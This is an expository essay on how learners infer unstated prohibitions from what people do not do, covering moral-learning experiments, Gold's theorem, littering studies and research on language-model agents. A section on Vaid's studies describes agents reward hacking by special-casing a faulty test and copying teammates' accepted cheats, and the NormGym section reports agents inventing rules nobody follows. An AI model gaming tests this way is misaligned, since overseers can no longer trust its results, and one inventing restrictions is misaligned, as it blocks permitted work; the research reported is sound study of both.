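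In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) tested the related prediction that an absence should count as stronger evidence when people would not have expected it. People's judgements in two experiments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) reported that even infants take account of how a sample was drawn as well as what is in it.

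### What violations teach

When the examples are violations, the size principle instead favours the smallest set of forbidden acts. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the principle to explain fine distinctions in people's moral rules, as an alternative to an innate moral grammar.

One such distinction is between doing something and letting it happen. A rule against leaving litter on the ground forbids both dropping it and walking past somebody else's, while a rule against dropping litter forbids only the first. If every violation the learner sees involves someone dropping litter, each one is evidence for the narrower rule.

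A single violation shouldn't be enough to show which rule applies. If the narrower rule forbids five acts and the broader one ten, one example favours the narrower by only 2 to 1. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the 2016 research inferred the narrower kind of rule from one intentional violation. They explain this by proposing that most rules people learn forbid acts, so people come to expect new rules to do the same. A learner who was 80 per cent sure of the narrower rule beforehand would be 89 per cent sure after one example. An innate bias could have the same effect, so this finding alone doesn't show where the expectation comes from.

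### What people assume about acts no rule mentions

A learner also needs a default for acts that no rule mentions. Philosophers call the assumption that such acts are allowed "natural liberty" and the assumption that they are forbidden "residual prohibition". Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people who learned prohibitions tended to assume everything else was allowed, while people who learned permissions tended to assume everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each still leaned towards natural liberty, but people were less inclined to assume a new act was allowed if it might cause harm. Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe the same influence of examples on defaults.

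In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic test with 80 adults. Participants read about mice on a farm that had four barns and a rule book with only two rules. When the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, participants rated going into the green barn at 1.93 on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). When the rules kept mice out of those barns, the rating was 5.74.

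Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, of a planned 120. When the rules forbade two barns, 25 of 35 children said the green barn was allowed. When the rules permitted two barns, 23 of 34 said it was not allowed, though this was just short of statistical significance. Children and adults differed most when mice had to visit two barns. Adults tended to think the green barn was not forbidden, but 23 of 33 children thought going in was not okay. This caution resembles the protests of three-year-olds when a puppet did something different from what an adult had done.

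The participants could reasonably assume residual prohibition (whatever isn't expressly permitted is forbidden), because they had reason to think that the rule book was complete and that somebody had chosen its contents to inform the mice. The newcomer at the college also sees only permitted conduct, but has less reason to assume this, because students don't cross a court to show a newcomer everything they are allowed to do there.

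### How children learn what not to say

Grammar is the best-studied case of inferring what people avoid from what they do. English speakers say "the ball bounced" and "the clown bounced the ball". They also say "the girl laughed", but not "the clown laughed the girl". Hardly anyone teaches children this exception. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' approval depended mainly on whether a child's sentence was true, not whether it was grammatical. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark found in 2003 that parents often repeat a child's mistaken sentence in a correct form. Children may therefore get more correction than Brown and Hanlon's results suggest, but they have to recognise it as such.

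In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone. The learner hears an endless series of sentences that eventually includes every sentence in the language. After each one, it guesses the language. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes that guess.

Suppose there is a set of languages in which every sentence is a string of ha's. One language allows any number of ha's, and each of the others has a maximum. A cautious learner always guesses that the longest sentence it has heard is the maximum. If there is no maximum, it will keep changing its guess forever. A bolder learner might decide after hearing a sentence of 50 ha's that there is no limit. If the maximum is 50, it will never hear anything that proves it wrong.

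Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a set that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Corrections make the task much easier. If somebody says that 51 ha's would be wrong, the bolder learner can abandon its mistake.

Gold's assumptions are demanding, however. The learner has to identify each language exactly, whatever order the sentences come in, even an order chosen to mislead it. Gold suggested several ways children might escape the problem. Human languages might vary so little that children have few possibilities to consider, which resembles the view that learners expect rules. Children might receive corrections that researchers haven't recognised, as the view based on sanctions would suggest. Or the order of the sentences they hear might be restricted, which would leave room for learning from conduct alone.

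James Horning showed in 1969 that a Bayesian learner can identify a broad class of grammars from correct sentences alone, provided that the grammar also determines how often each sentence occurs and the learner hears sentences at random in those proportions. In the laughter example, if longer laughs were allowed, one should eventually turn up. As with the size principle, the longer the learner waits without hearing one, the more likely it is that 50 is the limit.

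### Entrenchment and pre-emption

Linguists have proposed two ways children might use such statistics. According to the entrenchment account, each time a child hears "laugh" used in the usual ways, "laughed the girl" seems less acceptable. According to the pre-emption account, the child learns mainly from hearing another form, such as "the clown made the girl laugh", where the missing one would have worked.

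Suppose that if "laughed the girl" were correct, speakers would choose it 30 per cent of the time when they wanted to say that someone had made a girl laugh. The chance of hearing "made the girl laugh" ten times in a row would then be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A thousand sentences such as "the girl laughed" would add little evidence, because their speakers weren't trying to say who caused the laughter. Pre-emption takes account of how likely people would be to use the missing form, as the lawn calculation takes account of temptation, whereas entrenchment is closer to counting how often the verb is used.

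Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg tested pre-emption in *Learning What Not to Say* (2011). English speakers avoid "the asleep boy" and say "the boy that's asleep". When adults heard an invented adjective, "ablim", in phrases like "the hamster that's ablim", they became less likely to put it before a noun. But they discounted this evidence when "ablim" was part of a longer phrase that English would put after the noun anyway, which gave another explanation for its absence before the noun.

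### Language models and unattested forms

Language models face a version of Gold's problem because they learn to predict text, which consists mostly of things people did say. But a model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of words that occur, it must lower the probability of others.

English allows "the book was read by Ann" but not "five days was lasted by the holiday". *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Cara Leong and Tal Linzen, 2023) found that the probabilities GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave to such sentences closely matched people's ratings of them. In a 2024 study, Leong and Linzen altered the text used to train models. Changing how often a verb appeared in the passive affected the models' acceptability scores for its passive form, but changing the evidence about the verb's meaning did not.

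What a model learns about a form depends on related sentences in the training text, not only on whether the form itself appears there. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models* (2025), Qing Yao and colleagues trained small models on edited text and tested whether they preferred "gave Ann the book" or "gave the book to Ann". Even when the text was edited so that these two constructions no longer tended to put shorter phrases first, the models still tended to do so, because they could learn the pattern from other sentences. A model that learns conduct in this way might accept an act it has never seen because similar acts are common.

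Low probability is also an imperfect sign that a sentence is wrong, since a correct sentence may be improbable just because its topic is unusual. Researchers reduce this problem by comparing sentences that differ only in form.

### Whether language models notice what is missing

A learner can avoid a form that nobody uses without noticing that it is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The best model scored 71.2 per cent on a measure that penalises both overlooked omissions and false reports. When three models had to find inserted lines instead, they scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on computer code.

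Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of a text against one another, has nothing to weigh where a line is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 per cent on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

Later studies found similar problems in less artificial tasks. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to check clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note lower than the intact version, where guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions didn't make the judges detect missing facts reliably.

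Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version of this method found 36.9 per cent of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the intact ones. A learner of prohibitions could do something similar by listing what people would probably do if nothing were forbidden, then checking which of those acts never happen. But the learner has no transcript of the acts that a rule prevented, so it has to imagine them.

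Making such a list may be difficult. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at judging whether an item belonged to a set than at listing the whole set, and that their mistakes were mostly omissions. When models wrote tests for computer programs, the tests accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct solutions, because the models invented requirements that the task didn't contain. If a model listed a community's permitted acts with similar omissions, it could forbid much of what the community allows. However, when a short rule defined the set, letting a model reason before answering closed the gap between judging and listing.

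A learner must also know whether its record is complete. If a full index of a conference's papers contains no title with a certain phrase, there was no such paper, but there may still be one if the phrase is only missing from the top 20 search results. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this distinction on three smaller models. Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" to 37 to 76 per cent of the questions that their records couldn't settle. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 12 and 28 per cent. The models did worst when only the type of source hinted that the record was partial, recognising at most 28 per cent of those cases under the four main prompts. A model that learned rules from a few hours of video could make the same mistake and assume that people never do anything it didn't see.

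### Where grammar and prohibition differ

Learning from absence is easier in grammar than in most cases. A speaker who avoids "laughed the girl" usually expresses the same idea another way, so the listener hears an alternative to learn from. Someone who would like to sing in the common room may just stay quiet, which gives an observer no alternative to notice. Children also hear a great many sentences, while the newcomer may never see anyone with a good reason to climb onto the chapel roof.

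Some other prohibitions are easier to detect than grammatical ones because people often have something to gain by breaking them, while speakers rarely gain much from an ungrammatical sentence. If a late student walks around dry grass instead of cutting across it, that one detour may be better evidence of a rule than dozens of sentences in which a verb happens not to appear in a certain form.

A more basic difference is that usage helps to decide what is grammatical. "Disappear" did not ordinarily take an object in English, but people began to say that a regime had "disappeared" its opponents, and this is now accepted. But if students start crossing the lawn at night, the college may still forbid it. So a child who learns how people speak has learned most of correct speech, while a newcomer who knows exactly where everyone walks may still not know where walking is allowed.

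## Whether "people do not" supports "one must not"

Suppose the newcomer has watched for a year and is certain that nobody at the college crosses the lawn. To get from this descriptive norm to an injunctive one, the newcomer still has to conclude that people would disapprove of crossing it. Whether they would disapprove is a question of fact, and what they do may be good or poor evidence of the answer. That makes it an easier question than the one philosophers have long asked, which is whether any fact can show what is right or wrong.

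### Litter in a car park

Most Americans disapprove of littering, yet some places are full of litter. Cialdini and colleagues used this in their 1990 experiments to put the two kinds of norm in conflict. In the first, 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so they had to take it with them or drop it. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter. On the way to the car, each person met a stranger, secretly working for the researchers, who either walked past or dropped a handbill. The fourth experiment, with 127 people, compared scattered litter with litter swept into three piles. The table shows how many people dropped their own handbill.

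| State of the floor | Stranger walks past | Stranger drops a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (first experiment) | 14% | 6% |
| Littered (first experiment) | 32% | 54% |
| Littered (fourth experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles (fourth experiment) | 29% | 18% |

If people simply imitated the stranger, they would have littered more in the clean car park too. Cialdini and colleagues think the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people did there. The drop from 14 to 6 per cent could have been chance, but a third experiment, with 484 residents of a women's dormitory, found a clearer drop. When the area by the mailboxes was clean, 10.7 per cent of residents dropped a leaflet. With a single piece of watermelon rind on the floor, 3.6 per cent did, and with litter all over the floor, 26.7 per cent did.

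In the lawn calculation, one person crossing the grass made the newcomer less sure that there was a rule. The rind, by contrast, made residents less likely to litter, probably because they already knew the rule and a lone violation reminded them of it. Cialdini and colleagues accept that the rind may have reminded residents of other people's disapproval as well as of how clean everyone else had kept the floor.

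The result for the swept piles is the most useful for a learner. There was just as much litter on the floor, so the evidence of what people did was the same, but the piles suggested that somebody had minded enough to sweep. Among people who saw the stranger drop a handbill, the piles cut littering from 45 to 18 per cent. The researchers got the idea during the first experiment, when the wind blew their litter into a neat line against a wall and almost nobody added to it.

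All these experiments measured behavior. A driver who drops a handbill on a dirty floor may still think littering is wrong and that others would agree. The results show that people can follow a descriptive norm even when it conflicts with an injunctive one, but they don't show that people confuse the two.

Signs can also set the two norms against each other. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) tested signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. Telling visitors how much others stole was most likely to increase theft, while telling them how much others disapproved was most likely to reduce it. A researcher named Winter tested signs about leaving the trail in two Californian parks. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 5 per cent of hikers left the trail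 when a sign asked them not to, 18.7 per cent when a sign told them that many past visitors had, and 30.9 per cent when there was no sign. The sign about past visitors may have helped because it also said that those visitors had changed the park's natural state, which hints at disapproval.

### How people get from common to approved

Researchers who ask people what they believe find that the two norms are closely linked. In 2015, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used the implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair two ideas, and found a strong link between "common" and "moral". Their participants also inferred that common acts were approved of and that approved acts were common. In memory tests, they confused statements about what is common with statements about what is approved of. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*,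 reported that people judge both selfish and generous acts more favourably when they see that the acts are common.

*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable acts, such as cheating on taxes, on how frequent and how justified they thought each was. In many countries, people who thought an act was more frequent tended to think it more justified. A survey can't show which belief came first, though. Someone who thinks tax cheating is fine may assume that others agree, and therefore that many do it.

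Tworek and Cimpian (2016) found that people tend to infer what ought to be from what is common, and Roberts and colleagues found that children do this by the age of four. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, found that telling children how common an act was changed their beliefs about whether others approved of it and whether it was moral, but only for some kinds of act.

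*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements, from six studies with 2,671 adults. In the five main studies, participants read about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals, and rated each from 0 to 100. They then rated the same acts again after reading that either 20 or 80 per cent of the people present were doing them. The table shows the average change in ratings, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

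| Judgement | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Others think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| I think it is moral | +0.01 (could be chance) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

The right-hand column corresponds to the step from "people do not" to "one must not", and the changes there are small. Learning that an act was common changed beliefs about approval far more than learning that it was rare did. This may be partly because the results cover only acts that people view negatively. Participants probably expected few people to steal lunches, so they learned little from the 20 per cent figure. People who had thought an act was common lowered their ratings more when they learned it was rare, which supports this explanation.

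That explanation makes the participants look sensible, but it also means the study tells us little about a newcomer who has no idea what to expect. The acts in the study were also familiar. Participants already knew what most people think of cheating, while the newcomer has to work out what the college thinks about its lawn just by watching how people behave.

Deutchman and colleagues also compared the effect of frequency across kinds of act. According to Bicchieri's theory, social norms depend on what we expect of others, while moral norms and personal tastes do not, so frequency should affect judgements about harm less than judgements about fairness or convention. The results fit this prediction, but the differences were small. In each study, participants who learned that 80 per cent did something changed their approval ratings by about 24 to 30 points more than those who learned that 20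 per cent did. This gap was about 3 points smaller for harmful acts than for unfair ones, and about 6 points smaller than for breaches of convention. Learning that a harmful act was rare did not lower its approval rating, perhaps because the rating was already very low.

Frequency affected judgements about matters of taste roughly as much as judgements about fairness. If few people wear socks with sandals, the obvious reason is that few like the look, so we might expect a learner who reasons about motives to draw weaker conclusions about disapproval. The comparison gives no sign that participants allowed much for taste, though it can't show exactly how they interpreted rarity because it combines the effects of the 20 and 80 per cent figures.

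### When the step is sound

A newcomer can usually infer that a common act is permitted, but not that a rare one is forbidden. Imagine 1,000 things that a student could do in the college court, 50 of them forbidden. Students often do 100 of the 1,000, including two of the forbidden ones, so a newcomer who assumes that every common act is allowed will be right 98 per cent of the time. Students rarely or never do the other 900, but only 48 of those are forbidden. The rest, such as walking backwards round the court, are allowed. A newcomer who assumes that every rare act is forbidden will therefore be right only about 5 per cent of the time.

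The newcomer can do much better by considering which acts tempt people. Suppose students would often like to do 60 of those 900 rare acts, and 45 of the 60 are forbidden. For these 60 acts, inferring "one must not" from "people do not" is right three times in four.

By this reasoning, people are right to learn more from hearing that an act is common than from hearing that it is rare. They can still go wrong when violations are widespread. Conduct is good evidence of approval when people act openly, in front of others who could object at little risk to themselves. It is poor evidence when people hide their conduct, as tax cheats do, or when they gain so much from it that they persist despite everyone's disapproval. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, a visitor might reasonably conclude that the police rarely stop anyone, but many of those drivers may want an end to speeding outside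 their own houses.

People seem to make some allowance for this. In *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues describe earlier work by Bicchieri and Kuang, who compared how strongly people infer approval from frequency with how strongly they infer frequency from approval. For good acts, the inference from frequency to approval was stronger. For bad acts, the pattern varied, and this inference was weaker in about 45 per cent of cases. Bicchieri and colleagues designed a survey of 200 Italians to test whether this pattern holds more widely. They also planned to test whether people infer less approval when an act usually causes guilt or harms society, and whether conservatives change their expectations less than others do.

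Some of the evidence does look like bias, however. Confusing "most people do this" with "most people approve of this" in a memory test is a mistake rather than an inference. Eriksson and colleagues also found that frequency affected participants' own moral judgements. This could be reasonable if participants thought the majority knew something they didn't, but that explanation is hard to believe for selfish acts. Deutchman and colleagues found a much smaller effect on people's own moral judgements, so the bias may mainly affect beliefs about what other people think.

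That kind of bias could still mislead a whole group. Deutchman and colleagues' participants thought the frequency of a behavior would sway other people's moral views much more than it swayed their own. If everyone in a group reasons this way, a period of open cheating could convince each member that the others have come to accept it, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The group might then stop objecting, leaving newcomers no disapproval to learn from.

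No experiment described here varied whether people did the act openly or how much they stood to gain, the two factors that should matter most. If participants inferred as much approval from secret cheating as from open cheating, that would be much clearer evidence of a bias than a link between how common an act is and how moral people judge it to be.

### Language models and the pull of the ideal

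Language models learn from text that describes both what people do and what they should do, so they might also conflate the two. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, and separately for the ideal amount. They then asked for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, this number was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

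Their figures give a reason to doubt this result. The first number averaged between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 categories, including calories in a day, where it was 3.7. The ideal number of lies, parking tickets or drunk drivers is zero, so a model that answered "about 3" to everything would often land on the ideal side by chance.

Another of their tests avoids much of this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, each with a grade. The hours averaged about 45. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave long hours the best grades. In another, short hours got the best grades. The model reported the average accurately in both, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers shifted towards the hours with the best grades. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), which summarises a later,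 larger version of this research, reports the same kind of shift across 500 real concepts and 15 models. The shift was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. When GPT-4 played a doctor estimating patients' recovery times, its estimates were shorter than its own average more often than chance would explain.

Here the ideal distorts the model's estimate of what is typical, whereas people in Deutchman and colleagues' studies inferred what is approved from what is typical. The error could still affect how a model learns prohibitions. A model that overestimates how well students behave would underestimate how many would cut across an open lawn, so it would learn too little from seeing them walk round. It might avoid this by estimating an average instead of simulating individual students, since GPT-4 reported the average accurately when asked for it.

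Researchers can also ask about the two norms separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes asking models whether it is right to report someone's wrongdoing, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. A model that confused the norms would tend to give matching answers to the first two questions, even where people don't do what they think is right.

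### Agents that cheat after seeing a teammate cheat

Agents built on language models increasingly work in teams, where they can see how others behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one of them reward hacks, meaning that it earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked, and most of them used gpt-5.6-luna.

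Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised it and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of the code that teammates had submitted. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments that differed in their details, so small differences between rows mean little.

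| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no statement of how acceptance worked | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

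Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents that saw one of these cheats went on to copy it. That is well below 94 per cent, so rejection helped. But agents that saw a rejected cheat were still about five times as likely to cheat as agents working alone.

Of the two explanations for the copying, Vaid prefers the one in which agents infer from an accepted cheat what the group tolerates, much as a driver might from a littered floor. A single sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. Identical cheating code also spread more when labeled "accepted" than when labeled "rejected".

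Vaid also considers the other explanation, that agents learned how to cheat from the record. That would explain why so many copied a cheat they knew had failed review. In one experiment, showing a lone agent working cheat code from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Saying that an accepted teammate had written the code made no further difference. Both explanations probably hold, just as a person who watches someone climb a college wall may learn both that climbing is tolerated and where the footholds are.

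An honest teammate could counter the cheat by posting a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After such a warning, only 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent still did when it had already been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each seeing the unlabelled work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to spread the cheat. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, and 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second programming problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

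The effect of adding one accepted cheat to the record also depended on the model. Cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a language model can see that others' cheating was accepted and still follow a stated rule.

These agents had the rule in writing, so they weren't learning an unstated prohibition. What they saw made them less likely to follow a rule they already had, and they might break a rule even more readily if they had only guessed it from others' restraint. One of Vaid's smaller experiments tested the effect of restraint itself. Agents saw the work of six teammates who had kept the rule and failed the faulty test. If agents took "nobody here cheats" to mean "one must not cheat", this should have made them more honest.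 Instead, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of the 155 who saw an empty record. The agents may have learned mainly that honest work would fail.

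## Whether language-model agents learn local rules by watching

Vaid's agents were given the rule in writing. In two other studies from autumn 2026, language-model agents joined communities without being told the rules. They learned some of the rules, but in the study that compared sources of evidence, they learned mostly from being penalized themselves.

### A café with a hidden rule

In NormGym, Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The café is a grid, and on each turn an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has an errand with two parts, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Simple planning programs control the other agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts mark their social groups. One hidden rule applies to everyone. An agent that breaks it gets a red cross, visible to everyone, for one turn. The newcomer earns 10 points for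 each part of its errand and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the points for a whole errand.

The 50 rules are arbitrary, so that a model can't simply recall them from its training. They fall into four families.

| Family | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step right from the counter, then straight back |
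| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

Twelve of the 50 rules are worded as things no agent may do. Many of the others are requirements, but with so few options, a requirement often has the same effect as a prohibition. For example, a rule that everyone must leave by the left door bans using the other two doors.

The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café and writes down its best guess at the rule after each turn. It then uses its last guess on three new errands in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank. To tempt the newcomer, Li and colleagues arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule. If the bottom door is forbidden, for instance, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where that door is nearest. The newcomer passes only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the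 rule. The table gives the percentage of café errands passed.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human attempt at each rule | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

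Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places, passing 51.3 per cent of errands, so most of what it had learned was not specific to the café. Four smaller open models passed at most 4 per cent in either setting.

Finding the rule was the hard part for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the rule, and Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, ignoring violations. Li and colleagues also trained conventional trial-and-error learners for a million turns on each rule. The better kind passed 12.7 per cent of café errands. These learners spent about 55 per cent of their turns waiting, which avoids penalties but doesn't complete the errand.

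The human figure shows that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show how well people usually do. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random set of 25, or about four attempts per rule, and Li and colleagues report the best attempt at each. If each person had a 40 per cent chance of passing, at least one of four attempts would pass 87 per cent of the time. An average person might therefore do worse than Opus 5, or much better.

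### Their own penalties and other agents' behaviour

To track what the models were learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each guess with the true rule and score it from 1 to 7. Human raters mostly agreed with its scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then levelled off, although the agents kept breaking the rule and receiving penalties.

Guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the rule itself, less after it saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. People who played the same game said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own violations.

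In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 turns, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. The model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself.

One more compliant move usually gives a learner little new information, so the weak effect of compliance is not necessarily a failure. The 173 moves are much stronger evidence of a failure. Each one broke the rule in which the model had confidence, like a student walking across the grass in front of a silent porter, and even a few should have lowered that confidence.

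The design may also have made other agents' penalties harder to use. The model had a written record of the last ten turns, including everyone's positions and its own violations, plus up to five of its own older violations. Other agents' violations appeared only as red crosses in the current picture. To use one later, the model had to notice the cross and mention it in its reasoning. Some of the gap between first-hand and observed evidence may therefore come from failing to notice or remember the crosses. That can't easily explain the 173 moves, because no crosses were shown in those cases.

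### Rules that nobody was following

The models' final guesses often included rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues split each guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules that Opus 5 stated, 43 per cent were invented and 29 per cent only repeated its instructions, such as the one to avoid collisions. When the hidden rule was about the shape of the queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Tan's learner likewise found most of the real rules along with many false ones.

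The pass rate mostly hides this kind of mistake, because a newcomer that avoids a permitted area can still pass if there is another route. Testing whether it knew what was allowed would take errands that require entering permitted areas an overcautious agent would avoid.

### Training a small model on the task

To improve performance, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and kept 17 for testing, with a separate model for each family. Training raised the model's accuracy at picking the true rule from a list from 16.6 to 47.0 per cent on unfamiliar rules. Its accuracy at judging whether another agent's move broke the rule rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

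These skills barely carried over to the café. The untrained model passed none of its errands under the 17 test rules, and neither did the model trained to judge other agents' moves. Training it to choose its own moves as well raised the pass rate to 7 of 51 errands (13.7 per cent), but its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what others did. A model can evidently learn to judge another agent's move when asked without using that judgement to work out a rule for itself. Larger models might benefit more from the same training.

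### A debate that newcomers must earn their way into

Wynn and colleagues built a community with rules about how to write. Two established members, both running GPT-5 nano, discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer running a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The newcomer answers more accurately when it can read the members' reasoning, but the members share that reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed their rule. Otherwise they reply "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer moves from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

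The 48 rules include using a smiley face, starting with the invented word "gramblix" and ending with a farewell. Thirty-eight only require something to be present. Four set an exact number of paragraphs or of uses of a certain word, four replace an ordinary word with an invented one, such as "velmish" for "a", and two limit a message to fewer than 30 or 50 words. The study is therefore mainly about obligations, which are visible in every message the members write. None of its rules simply bans a particular word or topic.

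The two length limits are the closest to a plain prohibition, and newcomers followed them only 15 and 23 per cent of the time on average. For most rules that required a certain symbol or emoji, the figure was between 39 and 65 per cent. But explaining the answer to an expert question in under 30 words is hard, so a newcomer could have worked out the limit and still exceeded it.

A newcomer with nothing but a memory of its last ten discussions rarely followed any rule, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four versions:

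- Direct Edit reads the members' conversations and makes the message consistent with them.
- Infer + Edit reads the same conversations, writes down the rule it thinks the members follow, and edits the message to fit.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with messages from the newcomer that they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it.

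The first two learn only from examples of people following the rule. Direct Edit did best of the four, with newcomers following the rule about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model used, scoring 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B, 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need some explicit structure for reasoning about norms, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that structure. The instructions for three of the modules mention a hidden norm or criterion, while the memory-only newcomer's don't. Mentioning one might itself have helped, which would fit the view that learners expect rules. But Direct Edit's instructions don't mention a rule either, so probably much of the improvement came from having a second model edit the message to look like the members' messages.

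An agent can often follow rules like these by copying others, without working out what is required. Copying could also keep it from breaking many prohibitions, since it would leave out whatever the others leave out, but it still couldn't distinguish the omissions that were required from those that weren't.

### Copying habits that do not matter

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that had nothing to do with the rule. In one community the rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, and the irrelevant habits were using a star symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message had to contain all four.

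Newcomers that followed the real rule better also tended to copy more irrelevant habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Copying was somewhat less common with the two modules that took account of refusals. Working out the rule more accurately didn't solve the problem, because the descriptions of it tended to include the habits too.

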